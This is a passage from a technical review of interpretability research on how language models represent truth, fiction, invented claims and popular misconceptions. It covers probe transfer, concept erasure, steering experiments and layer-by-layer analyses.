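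MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the set on which the first probe is to be tested, and v is a probe trained on that set. If the activations varied equally and independently in every dimension, this would be the ordinary cosine. In fact the study's activations vary along fewer than 200 effective dimensions, in a space of 8,192. Two probes can point in quite different ways in the remaining dimensions without giving different scores to any statement.

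Ordinary and Mahalanobis cosines can differ greatly. Suppose activations have two dimensions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The probes u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because both probes have the same weight on the dimension where activations vary most.

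The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the target set. A probe scores a statement as u · h, and the covariance between two probes' scores over a set of statements is uᵀΣv. If an empirical probe and a fictional probe give similar scores to sentences about Peter Pan, they will be about equally good at separating statements that are true in the story from false ones.

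With this measure, R² rose to 0.98. Ying and colleagues explain why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the scores are bell-shaped, the two groups are equally large and the best possible probe separates them widely, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and MCS ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

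where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When s is 0, 1 and 2, AUROC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92, while the Mahalanobis cosine is 0, 0.45 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. In their tests on 24 datasets, which included gender classification and general language tasks, R² stayed above 0.93. Ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06.

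Both v and the score gap require labelled examples from the target set, which limits the measure's practical use. To predict how well an empirical probe would work on religious claims, a researcher would first have to decide which of those claims to label true. The measure also works less well for the difference-of-means directions that Marks and Tegmark favoured, where R² drops to 0.79.

### Removing the shared directions first

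Good transfer does not prove that two kinds of truth use exactly the same directions. To separate what they share from what they do not, the researchers adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that finds a direction, deletes it and looks for another. Their version, Stratified INLP, starts with the most widely shared directions:

1. Pool the training data from every set, fit a probe and save its direction.
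2. Delete that direction from every activation and fit a new probe to what remains. Repeat several times.
3. Do the same with smaller groups of related sets, until little information remains that these sets share.
4. Fit probes to one set at a time, using only what is left.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so no direction can reuse a signal that the procedure has already deleted. The main analysis extracted the following numbers:

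| Data used to find the directions | Directions |
|---|---|
| All sets | 5 |
| Definitional, empirical, logical and fictional | 3 |
| Definitional, empirical and fictional | 6 |
| One set alone | 4 for each set |

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider-trading cases. Most of the final directions did well on their own set but scored close to chance on the others.

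The six directions shared by definitions, empirical facts and fiction suggest that the network represents fictional truth much like factual knowledge. But these counts depend on which sets the researchers grouped and when they stopped, so they don't measure how many directions the network contains. An appendix gives a longer sequence, with ten directions for the same three sets. The experiment supports the existence of shared and specific directions more firmly than it supports any count of them.

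The specific directions may also reflect subject matter or phrasing peculiar to one set of statements, rather than a separate kind of truth. Each activation has 8,192 numbers and each set has at most a few thousand statements, so a linear probe has many ways to separate true from false. A direction that works only on stories, for example, could reflect how Gemini tends to get stories wrong.

### Erasing one kind of truth

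The second procedure reverses the order, erasing one kind of truth before training the probes. It uses least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which removes a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. The researchers fitted the eraser to one kind of truth, such as fictional truth, and applied the same edit to the activations of all the sets. They then trained new probes on each set and tested every probe on every set.

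Erasing one kind of truth lowered AUROC on that kind to about 0.5, as expected. The probe for each other kind still scored perfectly on its own kind, so each kind of truth has some linear signal that survives the removal of another kind's.

After the researchers erased one kind of truth, transfer between the remaining kinds became uneven. A retrained probe worked well on some sets and failed completely on others, depending on which kind they had erased and which they had used for training. Neither a single universal truth direction nor five separate ones would produce this pattern. The directions more likely overlap in part, so erasing one kind of truth also deletes some of what two other kinds have in common.

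The researchers estimated the overlaps by assigning every possible group of sets an unknown amount of shared "capacity". In this model, a probe trained on set A works on set B to the extent that it relies on capacity shared by both, and erasing set E deletes the capacity of every group that includes E. They looked for the smallest total capacity that fitted the results before and after erasure. Most of it went to groups of three to six sets, such as the group containing ethical, definitional and logical truth. However, minimising the total favours capacity that several sets can reuse, so some of this sharing comes from the method.

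All of these directions were in the activations of the same layer, so the experiment gives no evidence that the network represents fiction and fact at different depths. It also did not test where the weights store them.

### Steering the model's answers

The researchers next checked whether the directions affect what a model does. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, a collection with short, verified answers. For each question they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and computed

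log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. Directions specific to one set raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In other words, the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5% in one case and fell by about 7% in the other.

Both effects were small. They were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model was already confident of the correct answer. Steering made almost no difference where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The useful directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the probability of the wrong one more.

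The test also favored the specific directions, because several of them came from collections of factual statements similar to SimpleQA, while the general direction also had to cover sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more damage than the general one. Every question was about the real world, so the experiment cannot show whether a model relies on a fictional truth direction when it answers questions about fiction.

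A direction may also steer better for reasons unrelated to the kind of truth it represents. Bhattarai and Alhanai built a steering vector for each of the five sets in six models, and measured how steadily strengthening the vector shifted the model's choice between two answers. Across the truthfulness sets and layers, this steadiness correlated at 0.69 to 0.86 with how cleanly the activations for true and false statements separated. A direction from a uniform set of statements may therefore outperform one from a mixed set only because the researchers could estimate it more accurately. Bhattarai and Alhanai leave open whether clean separation causes better steering.

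### The case for separate truth directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They tested how well a probe could predict whether the model's own answer was right on seven tasks: four sets of general questions, one of biology questions and two of mathematical word problems. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and two other models gave similar results.

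Probes transferred among the fact-recall tasks but mostly failed to transfer between recall, biology and mathematics. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, and it correlated at 0.59 with how well one probe worked on the other's task. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers in each activation. For most pairs of tasks, the sparse probes shared less than 15% of these numbers, but those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the closest pair, shared more than 30%.

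Even a probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. No weighted sum of separate probes for the six tasks could match the probe trained on the seventh either. A more flexible system, which routed each answer among 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

The truthfulness spectrum researchers offer two ways to reconcile these findings with their own. First, they attribute the modest correlation of 0.59 to the use of ordinary cosine, which gives weight to dimensions in which the data hardly vary. The sparse probes may also mislead, because two probes can rely on different dimensions that carry the same information. Second, general and specific directions can coexist, and a probe trained on a single task may not find the general ones.

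A change of measure cannot explain the failed transfer, though, since AUROC does not depend on angles. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the probes were predicting. The truthfulness spectrum study mostly used simple statements that the model did not write, while Azizian and colleagues tested whether probes could predict the model's own mistakes. The model may represent a wrong answer to a hard question as correct, and the signs of an error in calculation may differ from those of an error in recalling a date.

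The two studies mostly agree about probes trained on every kind of truth at once. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks came close to the specialised probes. But it performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, which would be odd if those probes overlapped much. A "general" direction could therefore be a sum of specific ones, with no single part of the network using that sum. The truthfulness spectrum paper suggests the same explanation for why its general direction is easy to read but poor for steering. If so, a probe that works for both fact and fiction might still combine two signals.

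In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed directions from the average difference between right and wrong answers in science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a collection of popular misconceptions. In two of the three small models they compared, the absolute cosine between any two of these directions was below 0.15. The science direction still chose answers in related school subjects 6 to 20 percentage points more accurately than the model's own word probabilities did, but it failed on TruthfulQA. Since nearly perpendicular directions can still transfer usefully, the failure on misconceptions is better evidence of a real difference than the angle is.

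### What the fictional set can and cannot show

The study labels "Peter Pan cannot fly" false, although read literally it is the true sentence of the pair, because Peter Pan does not exist. Outside the comics, "Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers" and the version labelled false, which names Tony Stark, are both untrue. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids choosing between the literal and fictional readings by treating fictional statements as neither true nor false.

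Given these labels, the strong transfer from empirical facts shows that the shared signal is broader than plain truth. It could be truth within the story, with Lewis's prefix left unstated. It could also be general acceptance, or the close association between Captain America and Steve Rogers.

A probe's transfer to fiction does not show that the network rates fiction as highly as fact, because AUROC within the fictional set is unaffected by any overall gap between the two. Such a gap would suggest a separate frame signal and would be visible in the raw scores on a common scale.

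The fictional examples are also easy in one respect, because the names identify the frame. "Peter Pan" belongs to one well-known story, so the network does not have to combine the claim with a separate frame, as it might for the unnamed moon deity. None of the researchers' examples puts the same sentence in two frames that give it different labels.

A probe might also transfer between sets by detecting negation rather than truth. Gemini produced the false claims by altering true ones, so words such as "cannot" and "never" could be more common among the false claims in all four sets it wrote. The varied methods of making false claims reduce this risk, and the ethical set is a partial check because either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" can be the true reply. The researchers name only the two kinds of lying as general failures of transfer, so negation is unlikely to explain all of the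 transfer.

Garg (2026) measured such shortcuts in *How High Is 0.6?* by training classifiers on only the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without a language model. These classifiers were near chance on most sets but 97% to 99% accurate on number comparisons, which also appear in the truthfulness spectrum's logical set. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the wording classifier was 49% accurate, while probes on the activations were 97% accurate. Transfer between sets is therefore stronger evidence than a high score within one set, provided that the sets do not share a verbal clue. Garg did not test the truthfulness spectrum statements.

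These results do not extend easily to religion. The five sets include no religious doctrines, which some texts present as fact and others as error, whereas texts rarely disagree about what happens in *Peter Pan*. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also gives some reason for caution. In it, a probe that separated claims people once believed from claims they would have rejected was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. If that comparison used ordinary cosine, the angle alone does not rule out transfer, but a network may treat a discarded scientific theory differently from a famous story.

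## Fiction, invented facts and popular misconceptions: claims that do not fit true or false

The truthfulness spectrum probes had only two labels, so the researchers had to mark "Peter Pan can fly" as either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) added a third label, "neither", and found a signal for it distinct from those for truth and falsehood. However, this label covers claims that a model has no information about, and a model may have a lot of information about Peter Pan or Thor.

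### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that earlier truth probes rest on three mistaken assumptions:

- **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line.** A two-way probe then has to put unknown and contested claims somewhere on that line too.
- **The researcher's labels match what the model has learned.** "Bissau is in Congo" is false on any map, but a model that has never seen the name Bissau has no reason to represent the claim as false.
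- **The signal is at the last token.** In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", there is nothing to judge until "Latvia", and a longer sentence may continue well past the word that settles the matter.

They define the three labels by how much support a claim φ has in K, the knowledge the model acquired in training. The claim is true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold, false if P(not φ | K) reaches a threshold, and neither if both probabilities fall short. "Thor makes thunder" does not fit this scheme well, because the training text contains plenty of support for both the claim and its denial.

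The claims without support either way use generated names that occur neither in the world nor in fiction, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". These claims are combined with true and false statements about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. About half the statements in each set contain "not".

Their probe, sAwMIL, learns from whole sentences:

1. It treats a statement as a bag of token activations and gives the label to the bag. A first classifier looks for at least one high-scoring token in each positive bag.
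2. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens, but only from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia".
3. It fits an ordinary linear classifier that separates those tokens from all the others.

They train three such probes, each separating one label (true, false or neither) from the other two, then convert the three scores into probabilities. A calibration step called conformal prediction turns scores into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set with two labels indicates an uncertain prediction.

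In 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-way probes often confidently classified invented claims as true or false, even when calibration allowed them to abstain. sAwMIL did better on average and transferred best between claims about cities, medicines and words. Asking the models directly could not replace probing, since Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" far too often.

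To test whether the truth direction affects a model's output, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added or subtracted it just before the answer, such as after "The city of Riga is in". They compared the effect on the right answer with the effect on a random answer of the same length. The extra effect on the right answer, measured in standard deviations of the unexplained variation, was 0.439 for sAwMIL's truth direction and 0.155 for the difference of means. But a two-way method that models truth and negation separately reached 0.411, so a third label isn't needed to find a direction that changes answers. They did not add or subtract the "neither" direction, and it is still unknown whether the models use that signal.

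### Why true and false may not look like opposites

sAwMIL's directions for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites. Their effective rank, which would be close to 1 for two directions on the same line and cannot exceed 2, averaged 1.93. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as two ends of one axis.

Some of this may come from the third label itself. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3). Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites along the horizontal axis. Now compute a direction for each by subtracting the average of the other two groups:

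- true against the rest: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −1.5)
- false against the rest: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 1.5) = (−1.5, −1.5)

These two directions are perpendicular because each must also point away from the invented claims. sAwMIL fits its directions differently, but under the same constraint. The finding that invented claims have their own readable signal is therefore more secure than the finding that truth and falsehood are not opposites.

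### What happens when a probe must accept fiction

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, by Samantha Dies, Courtney Maynard, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, adds fiction to the same three subjects. The fictional claims include ones about the location of Bikini Bottom (the Pacific Ocean), treatments for imaginary diseases, and words from Roald Dahl's books and the Dothraki and Na'vi languages. The researchers label all of these "neither", even when they are true in the story.

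Their relabelling test starts with a probe that separates true statements from everything else. The researchers then change the label of every fictional claim to "true", train a new probe and count how many real truths it no longer accepts. They call these losses retractions. A small example with two-dimensional activations (x, y) and a threshold of 0.25 shows how one can arise:

| Statement | Activation | Old score: x | New score: x + y |
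|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Paris is in Ecuador | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Dededo is in Guam | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The old probe correctly classifies the statements about Paris and Dededo as true. The new probe has to tilt to classify the Bikini Bottom statement as true as well, and the tilt moves the Dededo statement below the threshold. The retraction rate is 50% because the new probe no longer classifies one of the two original statements as true.

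A second version of the test uses prompts instead of probes. The researchers put 100 fictional or invented claims in front of a real truth and asked the model whether that truth was true, false or neither. These are the median retraction rates across 21 models:

| Claims placed before the question | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names modelled on real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with names modelled on fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
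| Fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, only claims that hold in the story | 17% | 29% |

A list of invented claims made a typical model stop accepting about half or more of the truths it had previously accepted, compared with about a third or fewer for a list of fictional claims. The list with the smallest effect contained only claims that hold in the story. The full fictional list also included negated versions of the claims, and the extra "not" sentences could account for its larger effect, so the difference does not establish that models distinguish accurate from inaccurate claims about a story.

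The probes changed much less. This table gives retractions as a share of all the held-out true statements, pooled across the models:

| Claims relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.7–0.9% | 2.7–2.8% | 4.1–4.7% |
| Fiction | 2.1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Fiction, only claims that hold in the story | 1.7% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

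The researchers conclude that unfamiliar claims generally disturb a model's truth judgements more than familiar ones do, most clearly in the prompting test. They regard the probe results as broadly consistent with this, but those results seem to be much weaker support. In the probe results, familiar fictional claims disturbed judgements about cities more than invented claims did, and the two had almost the same effect for words. For medicines, random vectors disturbed judgements as much as invented claims did, even though the vectors have no meaning and match only the general statistics of the activations.

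The results also depend heavily on the choice of probe. When the researchers repeated the test with a difference-of-means probe, relabelling random vectors as true made it lose 73% of the true word definitions, compared with 11% when they relabelled fiction. They attribute this to the probe's dependence on group averages rather than to instability in the models.

The retraction rate can be low even when fiction lies far from truth. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so a new probe can often classify a distant cluster as true by using dimensions that barely affect its scores for real truths.

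### Familiarity, spelling and real words

Fictional names are spelled differently from real ones. Dothraki and Na'vi words in particular contain letter pairs that are rare in English. If invented names are based only on real ones, a gap between fictional and invented claims might come from spelling rather than from whether the model has learned the story.

The second set of invented names tests whether spelling made fiction less disruptive. These names, such as "Eustapor" and "Tsngawnol", follow the letter-pair patterns of the fictional names but belong to no story. In the prompting test they were at least as disruptive as the other invented names, so spelling does not explain why fiction was less disruptive in that test.

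As a check on familiarity, the researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the words naming the place, disease or category in a claim. These are the averages for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Subject | True claims | Fiction | Invented claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.248 | 0.182 | 0.021 |
| Medicines | 0.385 | 0.064 | 0.034 |
| Words | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.004 |

Fictional claims are eight or nine times as probable as invented ones for cities and words, but only about twice as probable for medicines. The gap in the prompting test was also clearest for cities and words, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

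Many fictional claims still differ from the invented ones because they contain real words. *Family Guy* places the town of Quahog in Rhode Island, and a reader can guess that a snozzberry is a type of berry. In "Dostab is a scencer", both nouns are meaningless. A model might therefore do better on the fictional list because it has learned the words, whether or not it has learned the stories. Testing claims about invented cities in real countries would help separate these explanations.

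Differences in how familiar a model is with the names involved could easily distort a comparison between science and religion. Thor appears in a great deal of text, so claims about him may behave like claims about famous fiction, while claims about the god of a little-documented tradition may behave more like claims about an invented name. If a probe separates physics from the obscure tradition but not from Norse myth, the cause may be how often the names appear in the training data. Such a study must at least match claims by familiarity.

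Unusual wording can also weaken the truth signal itself. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote true and false statements with typos, in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and in French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the results do not depend on whether a probe trained on the original wording still works. The probes separated true from false less well as the statements became less like the text the models were trained on. Archaic or scriptural phrasing could have a similar effect on religious claims, even if the network represents their content in the usual way.

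But familiarity does not fully explain this fragility. When Haller and colleagues compared school and professional subjects, the signal for US history was fragile even though its wording was relatively predictable to the model. The signal for electrical engineering was less fragile, although its wording was less predictable.

Some of the true claims that models retracted in the relabelling study are matters of convention. In 6 of the 21 models, the researchers found a group of retracted claims about places whose political status is disputed or ambiguous, such as Dededo in Guam. Other retracted claims involved rare words, or near-misses such as whether a violin is a string. These groupings are exploratory, because Claude Sonnet 4 proposed the themes and the researchers then merged them by hand.

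### Superstition and myth in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. It counts an answer as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. Claims that hold only within a belief system or tradition count as false, such as the paper's example, "Libras have friendly personalities". By this rule, "Thor makes thunder" is false, but "In Norse mythology, Thor makes thunder" should count as true.

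The questions show how easily a model can assume a fictional or superstitious frame that the question does not state. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the second-largest version said that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck. GPT-3 was also asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire. It advised inviting the vampire in and staking it, although the question specified "in real life", which ruled out a fictional frame. The reference answer is that no defence is necessary because vampires are not real.

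In the model families of that period, the largest versions were generally the least truthful. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. They infer that larger models had learned popular falsehoods more thoroughly from human text. Later models trained on human feedback or given a web browser did better, so the old scores are a poor guide to current systems.

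Automated scoring can go wrong even when an answer says it is describing fiction. Asked about ugly ducklings, the human participant wrote that in Hans Christian Andersen's fictional tale the duckling grows up to become a beautiful swan. Human evaluators counted this as true, but the automated judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues had trained to score answers, marked it false. They found that the judge tended to misclassify qualified answers. In an experiment on mythology, such a judge could misclassify a careful report of a myth as an endorsement of it.

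The reference answers can also be disputed. An outside validator disagreed with 7% of a sample, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreements were the validator's mistakes. *HalluLens* (2025) warns that some answers are wrong or outdated.

### What a probe learns from misconceptions

No published study appears to report probe results separately for TruthfulQA's questions on religion, superstition or myth. Haller and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA as a whole, but compared topics using MMLU, a collection of school and professional exam questions.

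Results for the whole of TruthfulQA suggest that probes trained on it learn something narrower than truth. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on TruthfulQA beat two methods based on the model's own outputs by nearly 20 percentage points on held-out TruthfulQA questions. But on some of the eight other datasets tested, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The science direction that Armstrong and colleagues computed also failed to transfer the other way, from school subjects to TruthfulQA.

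One plausible reason is that the answer people repeat is true in a list of capitals but often false in TruthfulQA. The true answers in TruthfulQA also tend to dismiss a popular belief, such as by saying that nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A probe could score well on TruthfulQA by detecting this dismissive tone, which would not help it with capitals. A probe trained on capitals could instead detect familiar associations, such as Paris with France, and would then favour popular false answers in TruthfulQA, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

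A truth signal learned from simple facts can transfer to much harder questions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes for Llama-3.1-8B trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. The same paper distinguishes factual correctness from faithfulness to a supplied text, because an answer that follows a false passage is faithful but incorrect. A claim about what a myth contains should be labelled by whether it is faithful to the myth, whereas TruthfulQA labels a mythical claim stated without that framing by whether it is factually correct.

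### How fiction can resemble truth and still form its own cluster

The truthfulness spectrum probes carried over from facts to fiction, which suggests that fictional truth resembles factual truth. Fictional claims could still form a group of their own in the same activations, even though that seems to suggest the opposite.

Suppose that a network represents only two things about a claim. Let a be +1 if people accept the claim in its usual setting and −1 if they reject it, and let f be 1 for fiction and 0 for claims about the real world. Researchers could label the same four statements in three ways:

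| Statement | a | f | Truth in the story | Fiction as "neither" | Literal truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | 0 | True | True | True |
| Paris is in Ecuador | −1 | 0 | False | False | False |
| Peter Pan can fly | +1 | 1 | True | Neither | False |
| Peter Pan cannot fly | −1 | 1 | False | Neither | True |

When fiction is labeled by truth in the story, a probe can learn *a* from the Paris sentences and rank the Peter Pan sentences perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If fiction is labeled "neither" instead, a probe can learn *f* and identify fiction as a separate cluster. The results are compatible because the probes read different properties of the same network.

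The relabelling test would not settle the question here. If a researcher marks both Peter Pan sentences as true, the score a + 2f, with a threshold of 0, classifies them as true without changing the score of either Paris sentence. The test would therefore record no retractions, even though fiction has its own cluster.

With literal labels, the kind that TruthfulQA uses, the probe trained on Paris now has an AUROC of 0 on the Peter Pan sentences because their labels have switched. As with the Greek and Norse moon deities, no linear probe that uses only a and f can classify all four statements correctly.

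## At which layers truth and context become readable

No published study appears to compare religious or folkloric claims with universal facts layer by layer. The nearest comparison, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, measured only the models' answers. The models gave religious claims low ratings when asked for their own view. When they answered in the role of the human participants, they stayed confident in a religious belief even after an expert could not explain it, whereas the participants themselves became less confident. Layer-by-layer results for religious claims could therefore depend on whose view the prompt asks for.

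Existing layer studies cover city locations, arithmetic, school science and short invented scenes. They are useful here mainly because they show that many factors other than the kind of truth can change how readability varies across layers.

### Simple facts are readable early but unreliable

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a separate probe on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the activations at the full stop that ends each statement. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. This result alone suggests that truth becomes readable an eighth of the way through the network.

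The researchers then tested the same probes on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. The probes, which were trained on plain statements, ranked the negated ones correctly only in the middle layers.

A score near 0 means the probe has found a strong signal that runs opposite to truth when the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark suspected a signal for how closely words are associated, which would produce this pattern. If science and myth had identical curves in the early layers, the reason might be only that both consist of closely associated words.

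### What the two-dimensional account explains

An earlier explanation of the negation failure comes from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*. They modelled the activation of a statement on topic i as

a ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μᵢ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both cases. The vector t_P is sensitive to polarity, so it points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

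The equation shows when a probe will fail. The difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P) for plain statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements points along t_G + t_P, and the gap between its average scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe therefore works on negated statements if t_G is the longer vector, ranks them backwards if t_P is longer, and cannot separate them if the two are equally long.

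Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. The general truth direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across both plain and negated statements, while a direction trained only on plain statements failed on negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma and Mistral families and concluded that this two-dimensional representation is universal across models.

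The newer study repeated the analysis at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1 model. The figures are the share of truth-related variation that each direction accounts for:

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| Middle layers | Falls | Becomes the larger |

This share scales roughly with squared length, so the equation predicts reversed rankings at layer 7, no separation at layer 12 and correct rankings later. The predictions for layer 7 and the later layers match the observations in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, and the prediction for layer 12 matches the 2024 result. Both directions are real, but their balance at layer 12 reflects a transition, not a permanent feature of how the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark's results for LLaMA-2-13B show the same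 transition.

The depth of the transition varies. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a direction trained on plain statements at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Vicidomini had chosen that layer for its performance on plain statements. This selection method can therefore pick a layer where the probe does not track truth.

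### Harder claims about the same cities

The most useful result in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* for the question of storage comes from tasks that all draw on one body of knowledge, the countries that cities are in:

| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle |
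| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Munich, Paris, Dortmund, Beijing. | Late |

Counting over two cities is easy because the model can check each city separately without keeping a count, but it gets harder with lists of three or more. On lists of five, a probe trained on lists of five reached an AUROC of 0.82 at layer 25, while a probe trained on lists of two reached only 0.57. Arithmetic also became readable in late layers, and probes trained on one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 did much worse on sums with two or three steps.

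A claim about five cities thus becomes readable many layers after a claim about one city, although both depend on knowing where the cities are. The difference must come from what the network does with that knowledge. The researchers could not separate the effects of task length and sentence length, because longer tasks also have longer sentences, but neither effect implies that the facts are stored in different places.

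They also put a question in front of each statement, such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth direction with the question was almost perpendicular to the direction without it. Perpendicular directions can still give similar scores, as Ying and colleagues showed, so the sharp drop in transfer between the two prompts at some layers is stronger evidence that the question matters. At layer 25, however, adding the question improved transfer from one-step sums to simple facts, raising the probes' average AUROC from 0.96 to 1.0. A few words of instruction can therefore change a layer curve, and a prefix such as "In Norse mythology" might do the same.

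### How preceding sentences change a verdict

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that wherever a probe of Llama2-7b did better than chance at judging whether a claim was true, the preceding sentences also influenced it. If a network first worked out whether a claim was true and only later took account of the context, there would be layers where a probe was accurate but unaffected by earlier sentences. For a conditional truth such as "Thor makes thunder", the plain reading would be in those layers and the mythological reading in later ones.

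Their main test used school science questions, each with a proposed answer. One asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the premises say that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The researchers trained probes without any premises and then added them. With one logistic-regression probe, at layer 16, the average probability that an answer was correct changed as follows:

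| Premises before the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, and called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Relevant, but called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The average was 0.50 without premises. Calling the premises incorrect weakened their influence but did not reverse it, so the probe was responding to more than what the prompt asserted.

On average, an unrelated premise moved this probe's score 90% as far as a relevant one did, and a string of random characters moved it slightly further than a relevant premise. Training a probe with the premises present cut both figures to between 50% and 60%. A change in score after adding "In Norse mythology" is therefore weak evidence that the network has taken the mythological context into account. A better control would be "In Greek mythology", which has the same form but should not support a claim about Thor.

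At least some of the influence is causal. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of a true premise towards falsehood in layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b, the probability of the conclusions it supported fell by at most about ten percentage points. They also compared two versions of OLMo-7B and found that the instruction-tuned version was more likely to treat the prompt's assertions as true in its later layers. Instruction tuning might therefore make a model more likely to accept a frame, such as a religion or a story, but none of the premises tested came from either.

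### The angle between truth with and without context

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context turns the truth direction itself. For each statement, the prompt instructed the model to write a completion that either supported or refuted it, with or without a relevant passage. One of the two completions is true and the other false, so subtracting their activations just before the first word gives a truth vector v. The angle between the vectors with and without context is

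θ = arccos( v_context · v_none / (|v_context| |v_none|) )

In all four models, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers, though never to zero, and then either levelled off or grew again. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle began to fall at about layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the smaller Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it stayed large until layers 14 to 16 and was smallest between layers 20 and 25.

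The right angles in the early layers probably do not mean that the network has two separate notions of truth. Probes were usually inaccurate in those layers, and two unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The later layers are more informative. In three of the models, the angle rose again there when the passage contradicted what the model had presumably learned in training.

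At the final layer, Adarsh and colleagues compared each relevant passage with random text from Wikipedia. This table shows how many degrees further the relevant passage turned the truth vector:

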